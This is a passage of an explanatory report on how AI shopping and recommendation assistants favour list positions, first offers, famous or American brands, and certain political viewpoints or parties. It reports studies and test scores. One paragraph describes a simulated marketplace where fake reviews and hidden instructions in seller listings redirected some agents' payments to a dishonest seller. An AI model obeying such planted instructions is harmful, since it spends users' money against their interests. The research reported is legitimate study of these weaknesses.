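Some evidence suggests that newer agents can handle long lists well. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), agents and people chose from 48 songs in random order. Most models showed little position bias, and people showed more. On some tasks, the bias could therefore matter less than ACES suggests.

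Some systems now return a choice and its probability without writing any text. Buecheler and colleagues tested one of these, Jev, in September 2026. When no cue or price difference separated the products, Jev chose the first one listed every time. It ignored most cues but would accept a 15.4% higher price for the strongest best-seller claim. A claim of 10,000 customers was worth a 2.0% higher price when Jev received the products as ordinary text and a 10.8% higher price when it received them as structured data.

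### When agents deal with sellers' agents

In an agent marketplace, the buyer's agent can contact sellers and compare their offers, so the order in which offers arrive may matter as well as list order. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated such a market for Microsoft in *Magentic Marketplace*, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses selling restaurant meals or building work.

In a test of list order with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. GPT-4.1 had shown a strong position bias in ACES, so the same model can behave very differently when the list is only a starting point for conversations.

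The agents were also biased toward offers that arrived first. Depending on the model and the market, they accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepted the third. At the low end of that range, GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses could gain more from answering quickly than from improving what they sell. A buyer who takes the first good offer loses nothing if the others are the same, so the harm depends on how often a better offer arrives later.

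Longer lists can leave buyers worse off. When the researchers gave agents 100 search results instead of three, consumers' total benefit (the value of what they got minus what they paid) fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many results they were given, so longer lists may also do little for the suppliers at the bottom.

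The simulation also tested dishonest descriptions, including fake awards, invented reviews and hidden instructions to choose the seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much easier to manipulate, and hidden instructions often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest seller.

Moving first can also help in bargaining. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), AI buyers and sellers traded in a simulated market. Agents on the side that moved second almost always opened at the worst price they could accept, which gave up all their potential profit.

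AI agents can crowd onto one supplier even when they judge well. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated 50 AI shippers choosing freight carriers. On the first day, the most popular carrier was the first choice of 14 to 37 of them, depending on the run. Given the same carriers, models from different companies had the same favourite, which in one case was the cheapest of the established, highly reliable carriers. Demand then pushed up the favourite's price, and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. When an assistant cites a website for free, there is no price to rise, so this correction wouldn't help the website's rivals.

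### The order of documents in AI search

For publishers, an early place among the pages an assistant finds is like a good shelf position. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a November study of ten models, gave each model a first page of search results in which some documents supported a right answer, some a wrong answer and some neither. The study changed only the order of the documents supporting the right and wrong answers.

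When the models had to search and open documents themselves, document order changed how often nine of the ten adopted an answer, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth, Fable, was unclear because too many responses were missing. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, the study detected an order effect only in Qwen3-Next.

A likely reason is that an agent doing its own search can stop before it reaches the better document. But the two set-ups differ in both how much evidence the model sees and how it sees it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Several models also declined to commit to an answer in most of the trials that required searching.

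If the pattern holds in commercial products, a publisher's place in the search results matters most before the assistant has opened its page. An assistant could reduce the effect by reading a fixed number of pages before it starts to answer, though this would take more time and computing power. The change would help a good page in fifth place, but not one the search never returned.

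## Do assistants favour established and home-country brands?

Assistants strongly favour a well-known brand over unknown ones when the products look identical, but they often choose an unknown brand if its price or ratings are slightly better. On many topics, models also recommend American companies far more often than European or Asian ones. A Chinese model leaned towards American companies too, so a bias towards the developer's home country doesn't explain this pattern.

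### Telling fame from quality

A brand can be popular because it is good, so an assistant that often recommends it may be serving users well. Incumbency bias is the extra exposure a well-known brand gets beyond what its quality explains. Counting how often an assistant names each brand can't separate this bias from the effect of quality. If a famous shoe appears in 60% of answers and an obscure one in 10%, the famous shoe may be better, or the model's training data may mention it more.

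As with self-preferencing, the most direct test is to swap the names on similar product descriptions. Researchers can then vary the gap in quality to measure how much better the unknown product has to be before the assistant picks it. Favouring a known brand can be reasonable, because buyers can learn things from a company's reputation that a listing leaves out, such as whether it honours its guarantees. To show that an assistant gives a name too much weight, researchers also need a measure of quality that fame doesn't affect, such as laboratory tests or blind trials.

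Most audits lack such a measure. Alipour and colleagues studied 44 Web3 enterprises, which build services on blockchains and often reward people for promoting them on X. The company KaitoAI ranks the 100 most prominent creators around each enterprise. The researchers asked Grok and Perplexity three questions about each enterprise, then compared the average citation share of a top-ten creator with that of a creator in the bottom half. The top-ten creator's share was 4.3 percentage points higher with Grok (95% interval 1.5 to 7.5) and 4.8 points higher with Perplexity (2.4 to 7.4). When Grok could search only X, the gap was 7.2 points (3.8 to 10.9).

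These must be shares of the citations that went to ranked creators. If they were shares of all citations, ten creators with an extra 4.3 points each would have at least 43%, but ranked creators made up only about 7% of Grok's sources. Grok's answers produced just 152 matches, or about four for each enterprise in the calculation, so a single citation could move a creator's share by 25 points.

The assistants favoured prominent creators more than random selection would. Alipour and colleagues gave three points for citing a top-ten creator, two for one ranked 11th to 50th and one for anyone lower, then divided the total by the highest possible score. Picking at random from 100 creators would score 53%, and Grok scored about 9 percentage points more. But KaitoAI's ranking takes account of content quality, so the top creators may have written better posts, or more of them. The audit can't show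 whether they were cited more than they deserved.

### What a famous name is worth

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash choose among ten skincare products, in English and Chinese. Every product had the same ingredients and price, a 4.5-star rating and 5,000 reviews. One had a real brand name, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names, such as PureGlow Essence. All three models picked the real brand in every one of 670 trials, whereas a model with no preference would have picked it 10% of the time.

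The preference may still be slight. When nothing else differs, even a slight preference can decide every trial, as with the sentence about a serial number that swayed GPT-4o.

Chu and Hou therefore gave an invented brand an advantage and tested it directly against the real one. The table shows how often the invented brand won.

| Invented brand's advantage | No advantage | Smallest advantage tested | Largest advantage tested | Estimated tipping point |
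| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher rating | 6% | 64% (0.1 stars) | 75% | 0.075 stars |
| Lower price | 4% | 67% (10%) | 82% | 7.3% |
| More reviews | 4% | 80% (twice as many) | 89% | 1.6 times as many |

The tipping point is the advantage at which each brand would win half the time. Chu and Hou estimated it by drawing a straight line between the first two results, so the true value could be anywhere between zero and the smallest advantage tested. Extra reviews may be the hardest advantage for a new brand to get, because they come from sales, which depend on exposure.

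The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With a 0.1-star advantage, the invented brand won 92% of trials with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude. Its win rate with Claude levelled off at about 43%, so for that model a better rating alone didn't outweigh the famous name. Clearly better specifications had a much larger effect. When the invented brand had them, the three models together chose the real brand in only 3% of trials.

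In a larger ranking test, product details explained 82% of the variation in rank, list position 6.5% and brand 1.2%. These shares depend on how different the researchers made the products. With mid-range specifications, the real brand's average rank was 1.5 out of ten and an invented brand's was 5.6. Both came first with excellent specifications and near the bottom with poor ones. A famous name would therefore matter most in a market where many products are closely matched, like the five shoes in the earlier example.

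Chu and Hou's results for AA batteries and USB cables were similar to those for skincare, where buyers find quality hard to judge. An invented brand with a rating 0.1 stars higher beat Duracell in 67% of trials and Anker in 43%.

Invented brands make the test better controlled, but a sensible shopper might also avoid a company that nobody has heard of. Chu and Hou argue that the models do not generally penalise unknown names, partly because the invented brands won easily with a small advantage, but a small penalty would produce the same pattern. The Chinese-language trials add to the doubt, because the real sunscreen brand, EltaMD, won every one at equal specifications even though it appeared in at most 20% of the models' top-five lists when the researchers asked for recommendations in Chinese. A brand may win because it is real and recognisable, even if it is not famous. Testing a market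 leader against a real but little-known rival would help to settle this.

The preference also matters only if the model sees the famous brand. In a small test of retrieval-augmented generation, the real brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average for similarity to the query. When the retriever passed on only five products, the real brand was never among them, and its recommendation rate fell from 100% to zero. Commercial systems are more complicated than this retriever, so they may treat well-known brands differently.

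### Claims that beat a famous name

An unknown brand can also win with a different description. Chu and Hou kept the specifications equal and added one of five kinds of marketing language to the invented brand's listing. Citing an invented peer-reviewed clinical trial with 120 participants raised the brand's win rate from about 4% to 73%. Customer testimonials raised it to 51%. Warnings about limited stock and other sales pressure raised it to only 10% to 13%.

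Chu and Hou found that a product would need an extra 0.17 stars or a 15.3% lower price to match the 73% win rate that the clinical claim produced. That rate is again an average across models that differed widely. The claim won 55% of trials with Claude and 99% with Gemini. A more aggressive version won 93% with GPT-4o-mini but only 9% with Claude.

Making a clinical claim gives invented brands almost no benefit when all of them make one. When one of nine invented brands made a clinical claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did, the real brand's share was 94%, which left the invented brands with about 0.7% each. An invented brand that kept its plain description while a rival made the claim got no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

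Chu and Hou compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone has a reason to do something that leaves them all worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit the challengers, who got nothing when none of them made the claim. Getting 0.7% is a slight improvement for them, unless the copy costs more than it earns. If the claims are false, users are worse off, and so are honest companies that won't make them.

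### American brands or home brands?

In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues built ChoiceEval, a test of which companies and places models recommend. They defined nine types of user, such as budget-conscious or health-focused, and had GPT-4o write 23 questions for each type on each of ten topics. In March 2025 they put all 2,070 questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They asked in English from Sweden and started a new chat for each question.

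To reduce each answer to a list of five, the researchers had GPT-4o extract the recommendations five times and kept the five names it extracted most often. A person then merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". For eight topics, the researchers compared how often American, European and Asian names appeared in these lists. They reported the ratios as logarithms, which the table converts back to ordinary ratios for six topics. Each cell gives the number of American recommendations for every European one, then the number for every Asian one.

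| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric cars | 2.4 / 4.3 | 3.1 / 2.4 | 2.0 / 2.1 |
| Running shoes | 4.8 / 6.8 | 4.4 / 7.2 | 3.0 / 9.1 |
| Laptops | 80 / 1.1 | 143 / 2.1 | 56 / 1.7 |
| Smartphones | 12 / 1.0 | 18 / 0.7 | 4.1 / 1.0 |
| Universities | 12 / 42 | 8.6 / 143 | 13 / 140 |
| Weekend cities | 47 / 47 | 5.5 / 15 | 0.4 / 1.4 |

The largest ratios probably come from comparisons in which one side had no recommendations. To avoid dividing by zero, the researchers added half a recommendation to each count, so 71 American recommendations against none would become 71.5 to 0.5, or 143 to 1. They also dropped any name that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses, so Asian universities that came up only occasionally may have counted as absent.

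Rienecker and colleagues write that the ratio for Gemini and GPT approached or exceeded 7 to 1 in every comparison, but their results contradict this for electric cars and smartphones, among others. Most rows still show a clear lean towards American brands.

DeepSeek favoured American names less strongly on average, but much of the difference comes from weekend cities, where it favoured European ones. Across the other seven topics, it made about 6 American recommendations for every European one, compared with about 10 for Gemini and 9 for GPT. DeepSeek and Gemini both made about 7 American recommendations for every Asian one. If models favoured their home countries, DeepSeek, which is Chinese, should have favoured Asian companies, but it showed no significant preference for Asia on any topic. English-language training data, which Rienecker and colleagues suspect is the main cause, would better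 explain why all three models favour American names.

Whether favouring home-country brands is a bias depends on who is asking. GPT included T-Mobile in 93% of its answers about phone services, and Gemini included Verizon in 88%. Those answers might suit an American but would be little use to someone in Sweden. If a question in English doesn't mention a location, the best single guess may be that the user is American, but the assistant could still state that assumption or ask where the user lives.

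The outside benchmarks vary in quality. Rienecker and colleagues compare Gemini's ten most recommended weekend cities, all American, with the ten cities that international travellers visit most, eight of which are in Asia. This comparison is weak because few people in Stockholm or Chicago would fly to Asia for a weekend. Universities make a fairer comparison because students can apply from abroad. The top ten in the QS rankings for 2025 included five European universities, four American and one Asian, while the models recommended mostly American ones. However, university rankings also partly reflect fame, because they are based in part on reputation.

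Newer models may behave differently, and naming a region in the question should help local brands. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, Żatuchin (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity about electronics marketplaces in the Nordic countries. Amazon appeared in 27% of answers, more than any of the other nine retail brands in the study, which included Finland's Verkkokauppa.com. The study may understate how often the assistants named Nordic shops, because it counted only the brands on its list. A better test would ask each model the same questions in several languages, with and without naming the user's country, and compare the answers with what people can buy there.

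### How much the leaders take

An assistant can favour the best-known brands and still name others. In ChoiceEval, each model's favourite brand on a topic appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers on average. Tesla appeared in 89% to 92% of answers about electric cars, depending on the model. These rates look less extreme when we consider how many brands each answer lists. If each answer named five of ten car makers at random, every car maker would appear in 50% of answers.

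Żatuchin found that brand mentions were only moderately concentrated. He put 250 questions to each of the three systems five times, in February 2026 and again in September, and counted how often the answers named each of ten brands in five industries. The Gini coefficient across an industry's ten brands averaged 0.30 in both months. It was highest in online retail (0.42 in February) and lowest in business software (0.19).

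The first version of the paper gave an average Gini of 0.28. Its software did not check for whole words, so it counted "they" and "key" as mentions of the consulting firm EY. Correcting this reduced the count of answers mentioning EY from 2,912 to 437. The average Gini changed very little, but EY fell from first to sixth in consulting.

In every industry, recommendations were less concentrated than company size. The difference was greatest in business software, where the Gini coefficient for company size was 0.81. The assistants named HubSpot more often than Salesforce, which has more than ten times HubSpot's revenue.

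This comparison makes the recommendations look more even than they are. A brand counts only once per answer, which limits how high the Gini can go for recommendations but not for revenue. If every answer named the same five of ten brands, the Gini would be 0.5, even though the other five were never recommended. Consulting answers named about five of the ten brands on average, so the industry's Gini of 0.23 is about half the maximum possible with lists of that length.

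Combining different questions can also hide concentration. Suppose the answers to each of ten questions name only one brand, and the brand is different for each question. The Gini across all ten questions would be zero, even though one brand received all the exposure within each question. Żatuchin found some of this pattern. For 204 of the 250 questions, at least one brand appeared in 80% or more of the answers, though often several did. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), another audit of brand recommendations, reported a Gini of 0.20 to 0.31 using raw counts, and 0.62 to 0.69 using a measure that gave equal weight to how each question divided exposure.

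The choice of brands also affects the results. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with a company that develops brand-tracking tools for AI, picked mostly revenue leaders and some regional challengers. On some questions the assistants preferred a specialist that wasn't on the list and so didn't count towards the Gini. For example, every answer about offering telehealth to patients named Doxy.me. A list of mostly established companies also can't show how far newcomers fall behind them.

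The assistants tended to name larger companies more often, with a rank correlation of 0.64 between company size and exposure. Since the study has no measure of quality, this could reflect merit, incumbency bias or both. Assistants also differ in which brands they favour. The three systems agreed on the most-named brand for 57% of questions in February, and in the mock store run by Allouah and colleagues, different agents gave the same products different market shares.

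### Do buyers pay more for known brands?

A preference for established brands costs users money if those brands charge more for the same quality. Zac and Gal (2025) argue in *The price of advice* that this happened in their €15 clothing experiment, where people who used assistants spent more than people who used ordinary search but didn't buy better-rated items. They found that spending rose with ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, and rose most with a version of ChatGPT told to promote expensive products.

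They give two reasons for the extra spending. Amazon's ordinary search tends to show best-sellers, while the assistants gave more exposure to established "top brands", which are often more expensive. The assistants also described products differently. When one participant wanted a black T-shirt, the assistant with sales instructions suggested paying a little more for one that would last longer. The experiment changed both which products were shown and how they were described, so it can't show how much of the extra spending came from the brands. Best-sellers are also established in a sense, so the assistants may have replaced popular products with well-known brands.

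Zac and Gal report in their ProMarket essay that people spent about €1 more, or about 7% of the budget, with the version that had sales instructions, but they give no standard error. The experiment had 265 participants in four groups, about 66 each. If spending within each group had a standard deviation of €3, the 95% interval for a €1 difference would run from roughly zero to €2. With a standard deviation of €2, it would run from about €0.30 to €1.70. The essay doesn't give separate figures for ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini, which matter most for judging the assistants people normally use. Their effects were smaller, and so harder to distinguish from chance.

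The claim about quality is weaker than the claim about spending, because failing to find a difference in ratings doesn't show that none exists. If the ratings of the chosen products had a standard deviation of 0.3 stars, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 0.1 stars.

Star ratings also measure satisfaction, which depends on the price. Buyers may give both a €7 T-shirt and a €12 T-shirt five stars because each is good for its price, even if the €12 shirt is better made. The assistant argued that a more expensive shirt would last longer, but buyers who review a shirt in the first week don't yet know how long it will last. The ratings therefore support only the narrower conclusion that people who used assistants spent more and didn't get better-rated clothes.

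*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) measured how much cash participants would accept in place of a live event they had picked. People who had only a chat assistant valued their chosen events less, took longer to search and were less satisfied. This supports the suspicion that chat doesn't reliably lead to better choices, though the study covered events, not clothing brands.

A cash valuation would also include what people will pay for a famous label. To find out whether the more expensive T-shirts were better, researchers could remove the labels and have people wear and wash the shirts for a few months without knowing the brand or price.

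## Which political and social viewpoints get space in an answer?

No trial can show whether a country should admit more immigrants in the way that wearing and washing two T-shirts can show which one lasts longer. People who disagree about immigration often disagree about what a good outcome would be, so there is no agreed way to score political and social views on merit. Auditors can measure how much space an answer gives each view, but they have to choose a standard before they can judge whether the division is unfair.

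A view's supporters may no longer recognise it once an assistant has reworded it, whereas a shoe stays the same however it is described. If an answer explained one position in its supporters' own terms and introduced the other with "a few critics claim", a count of mentions would still score the two equally. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a stricter goal, the Ideological Turing Test, under which Claude should describe each side's views in ways that side would recognise and support.

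### Four ways to divide the same answer

Suppose a user asks whether a city should keep cars out of its centre, and the assistant has 200 words for the competing positions. Three standards would divide the words as follows (the figures for public and expert support are invented).

| Position | Public support | Support among transport experts | Equal space | By public support | By expert support |
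| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the centre open | 45% | 5% | 50 words | 90 words | 10 words |
| Charge drivers to enter | 25% | 70% | 50 words | 50 words | 140 words |
| Close some streets | 20% | 20% | 50 words | 40 words | 40 words |
| Ban all cars | 10% | 5% | 50 words | 20 words | 10 words |

When an assistant gives positions equal space, the result depends on how it counts them. If it divides the answer into for and against restricting cars, leaving the centre open gets 100 words and the other three positions share 100. If it counts each position separately, a campaign could gain space by splitting into several slightly different positions, as suppliers can by listing the same item twice.

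Dividing space by public support requires deciding which public to count, since residents, commuters and the country as a whole may disagree. This standard also gives the least space to new ideas, which people may not support because they haven't heard of them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a related aim, distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match the opinions of a target population. This applies to the model's whole distribution of answers, so a model could satisfy it by recommending an open centre to 45% of users and a total ban to 10%, with each user hearing only one view.

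Expert support is a better guide to facts than to values. Transport economists may know how much a congestion charge would reduce traffic, but they have no special authority on whether cleaner air matters more than a shopkeeper's lost trade. An assistant could follow the experts on traffic and use another standard for the trade-off. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude come close to this, since Claude is supposed to be factually accurate on every topic and to present multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.

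### Covering every reasonable view

Ten words are too few to state a position fairly. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a fourth standard, Overton pluralism, under which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable. The standard requires the model to include each view but doesn't set how much space each one gets. If a fair statement takes 30 words, the four positions need 120 words of a 200-word answer, and the assistant can divide the other 80 by another rule.

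*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) breaks this standard into two measures. If H is the set of views that people support or regard as defensible, and M is the set of views in the model's answer, then

Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

The numerator of both measures is the number of views that appear in both sets. An answer that gives three of the four positions on cars, plus one that nobody holds, scores 75% on both measures. An answer that lists 20 positions, including all four, scores 100% for coverage but only 20% for validity. Neither measure accounts for space or tone, so a view dismissed in ten words can count as much as one described sympathetically in 140.

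The scores also depend on who decides what belongs in H. If a panel of motorists rejects a total ban as unreasonable, an answer that omits the ban has full coverage, and the validity of an answer that includes all four positions falls to 75%. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests letting H vary between groups of people, which would at least make the disagreement visible.

Definitions of the Overton window vary. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* defines it by which answers are "reasonable", while *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which covers training models to present several views, defines it by which answers are socially acceptable or viable at a specific time. In 1850, for example, an answer supporting votes for women would have been reasonable, but in most countries it would not have been socially acceptable or viable.

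Answers that cover more views can seem less neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that Overton coverage scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. This may be because a bland answer can seem neutral by leaving out every view that somebody would object to.

### Does conversation narrow what people ask?

Users also affect which views they see through the questions they ask. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants asked more one-sided questions, seeking support for what they already thought, with conversational search than with ordinary web search. This tendency was stronger when the model shared their opinion.

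One-sided questions reduce exposure to other views only if the answers follow the slant of the question. Suppose each answer gives 70% of its space to the side the question favours. If someone asks six of ten questions from their own side and the rest from the other, 46% of the text they read covers the other side. If they ask nine of ten from their own side, that share falls to 34%. If every answer divided its space evenly, the share would be 50% however they phrased their questions.

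The experiments used models that are now several generations old, and later research has more often measured what people learn than which views they see. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that conversational AI increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. That is reassuring about accuracy, but people can learn many correct facts while hearing only one side's arguments. Kirsten and colleagues looked at the answers themselves and found that AI systems covered about as many of the relevant concepts as ordinary Google results, or slightly fewer. An experiment with current assistants that recorded both the questions and the views in the answers would show whether the narrowing persists.

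### A model's lean is different from a view's exposure

Many tests of political bias give a chatbot a political quiz and place it on a scale from left to right. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, did this with seven chatbots and found that most had not changed much in response to the shift in US politics, with Grok the exception. Such a test shows which options a model chooses when it has to take a side, but not which views a user sees. A model might agree with higher taxes in a quiz and still describe both sides fairly when someone asks about tax.

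The measured political lean also depends on the test (*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice: LLM Political Bias Is Instrument-Dependent*, 2026).

A Danish study shows how much a model's political leaning can differ from the exposure it gives to different viewpoints. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes tests that Stephanie Brandl and colleagues ran in February and March on models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. When the models answered a questionnaire for election candidates, they all landed in the centre or left of it, near parties such as the Social Democrats and The Alternative.

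Brandl's team then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters, whose opinions came from real candidates' answers. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the centrist Moderates, and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. The models' own political lean would not have predicted Liberal Alliance's gain.

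### How developers test for even-handedness

Anthropic's test pairs requests from opposing sides of the same topic, such as one for an essay supporting Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay supporting the Democrats' policy. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges whether the two replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics.

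In Anthropic's November 2025 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic was grading its own products, but two competitors scored slightly higher, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation of the results. The set-up may still have affected the scores, because Anthropic tested Claude with the instructions it uses on its own site and GPT-5 without any such instructions, which it says can make an appreciable difference.

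The choice of grader matters most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, the second grader, sometimes accepted a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic ran this check on only a subsample of the prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair was even-handed, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise.

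This test measures exposure by comparing what two different users receive. A model that wrote an excellent one-sided essay for each of them could score 100%, even though neither would have seen the other side. Anthropic therefore also counted replies that acknowledged opposing views, and found them in 46% of Opus 4.1's replies and 35% of Sonnet 4.5's. Those figures are hard to judge, because a person who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments. The test also can't detect the neglect of a third viewpoint, because each pair covers only two.

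OpenAI built its test around what a single answer contains. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each that range from emotionally charged liberal wording, through neutral, to charged conservative wording. A grading model looks for five faults:

1. dismissing the user's viewpoint,
2. amplifying the user's slant,
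3. presenting political opinions as the model's own,
4. covering one perspective selectively when several are legitimate,
5. refusing to engage without a valid reason.

Only the fourth directly measures which views an answer presents, and the third is closer to measuring a model's own lean. OpenAI combines all five into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Selective coverage was among the three most common faults. Neutral questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The answers therefore follow a question's slant to some extent, so one-sided questions can narrow what people see.

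OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. It could be up to 1% if 1% of responses were political, or up to 10% if only 0.1% were. The test also excludes web search, so it does not measure any effect from the political lean of the news outlets that an answer cites.

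### When a party's view is present but softened

In an independent test, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026, *Polistemics*) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash short passages on where German and Dutch parties stood and asked the models to explain each party's position. Three other models judged whether the replies were accurate, impartial and suitably confident.

When the evidence was clear, the models treated the German parties almost equally, scoring between 94% and 99%. The average score fell from 97% to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, to 85% when they made it vague, and to 80% when they added a contradictory one, and the gaps between parties grew. Without evidence, Qwen scored 28 percentage points lower for the left-wing party Die Linke than for the other German parties because it often answered from memory. GPT-5.4 avoided this problem by declining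 to answer.

When two passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often reported only the first in the German tests. This could be position bias, but the first passage usually held the party's real position, so the models could also have reported it because it matched their training data. The pattern didn't appear in the Dutch tests.

All three models also softened the language of some parties more than others, especially Die Linke and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD). Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" partly reversed this for GPT-5.4, and the AfD benefited most. The passages were otherwise identical, so the party's name seems to have affected how the model described its view, much as a brand name can affect which product an assistant picks.

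The amount of softening is less certain. The judges disagreed about it much more than about other kinds of bias, and the researchers' rewriting had made the language of the parties' statements more intense. A reply milder than the rewritten passage could therefore be closer to what the party had said. This doesn't undermine the comparison with anonymous labels, which used the same passages.

### Who gets recommended to voters

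Voting advice resembles product recommendation more closely, because the assistant recommends one party over the others. Researchers can also test it against a known answer by building a voter profile from a party's own positions and checking whether the assistant recommends that party.

Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament, according to *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025). Fifteen parties had seats, so if the chatbots always ranked a profile's own party first, each party would come first about 6.7% of the time, and any two together about 13%.

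The actual spread was far more concentrated. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the far-right PVV came first in 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%. Those shares put the HHI at at least about 1,680, compared with 667 for an equal spread. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' own announcement, *AP warns* (2025), reports that one chatbot put one of these two parties first more than 80% of the time. The BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile matched their views exactly.

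Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) describes a "vacuum-cleaner effect" in chatbots' party recommendations: most progressive profiles went to GroenLinks-PvdA and most conservative ones to the PVV, while parties in the political centre got almost nothing. A party's popularity is no reason to recommend it to someone whose profile matches a different party, even if the spread might look less odd given that forecasters expected these two parties to win the most seats.

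A larger German study found a similar pattern on the right. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their opinions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, along with how much each issue mattered to them. They compared its advice with a formula that scores each party by its distance from the voter:

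Congruence = −Σ w × |x − z|

Here x is the voter's position on an issue from 1 to 11, z is the party's position as rated by political experts, and w is the issue's importance to the voter from 1 to 5. If a voter is at 8 on immigration and rates its importance 5, a party at 7 scores −5 and a party at 11 scores −15. The recommended party is the one with the highest total score across the three issues.

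Gemini agreed with the formula for 68% of voters. It recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, while the formula did so for about 20%, and 15% said they had voted for the party. Die Linke got 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the formula's. Most of the differences were between parties on the same side, left or right. Gemini moved voters to the AfD mainly from the conservative CDU/CSU and the liberal FDP, and moved Die Linke's voters mainly to the centre-left SPD.

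One explanation from Atkinson and Saproza is that Gemini may recommend the party that pushes hardest in the voter's direction instead of the nearest one. In the example above, it would pick the party at 11. This could explain the result for the AfD, but the same tendency should have helped Die Linke on the left, and Gemini recommended it less. Another explanation is that the AfD appears more often in the training data because it attracts so much coverage. The Dutch results fit this only partly, since the chatbots there also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young party with relatively little coverage.

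The formula is also only one possible benchmark. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research on the Swiss voting aid Smartvote in which seemingly small choices about questions, weights and how to measure distance substantially changed the recommendations. A different formula might have given the AfD more or less than 20%, so the size of Gemini's excess is uncertain. The Dutch finding that some parties almost never came first for their own profiles is more robust, because any reasonable formula should recommend a party to someone who agrees with it on everything.

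### Should assistants give voting advice at all?

The Dutch authority wants providers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. Refusing all requests for it would treat all parties equally, but existing safeguards are easy to get around. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude at first declined when a voter in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked it whom to choose. Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tried usually named a party when pressed.

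Refusal also deprives voters of useful advice. Following Gemini's advice would have brought just over half of the German sample closer to their party on the three issues, and taken about 12% further away. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. These figures overstate the benefit, because Gemini considered only those three issues, while voters may have had good reasons to support a party they disagreed with on them. Still, conventional voting aids mostly reach people who are young, educated and already interested in politics, so a chatbot could help people whom those tools miss.

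An assistant can also explain what the parties propose without recommending one. Michel Schimpf, who launched the chatbot Wahl.Chat before the German election, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that it relies on party manifestos and shows users when a party hasn't addressed a point. This avoids picking a single party, which is what made the Dutch results so concentrated, but a voter who asks about only two parties will still learn nothing about the others.

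## Does early exposure feed on itself?

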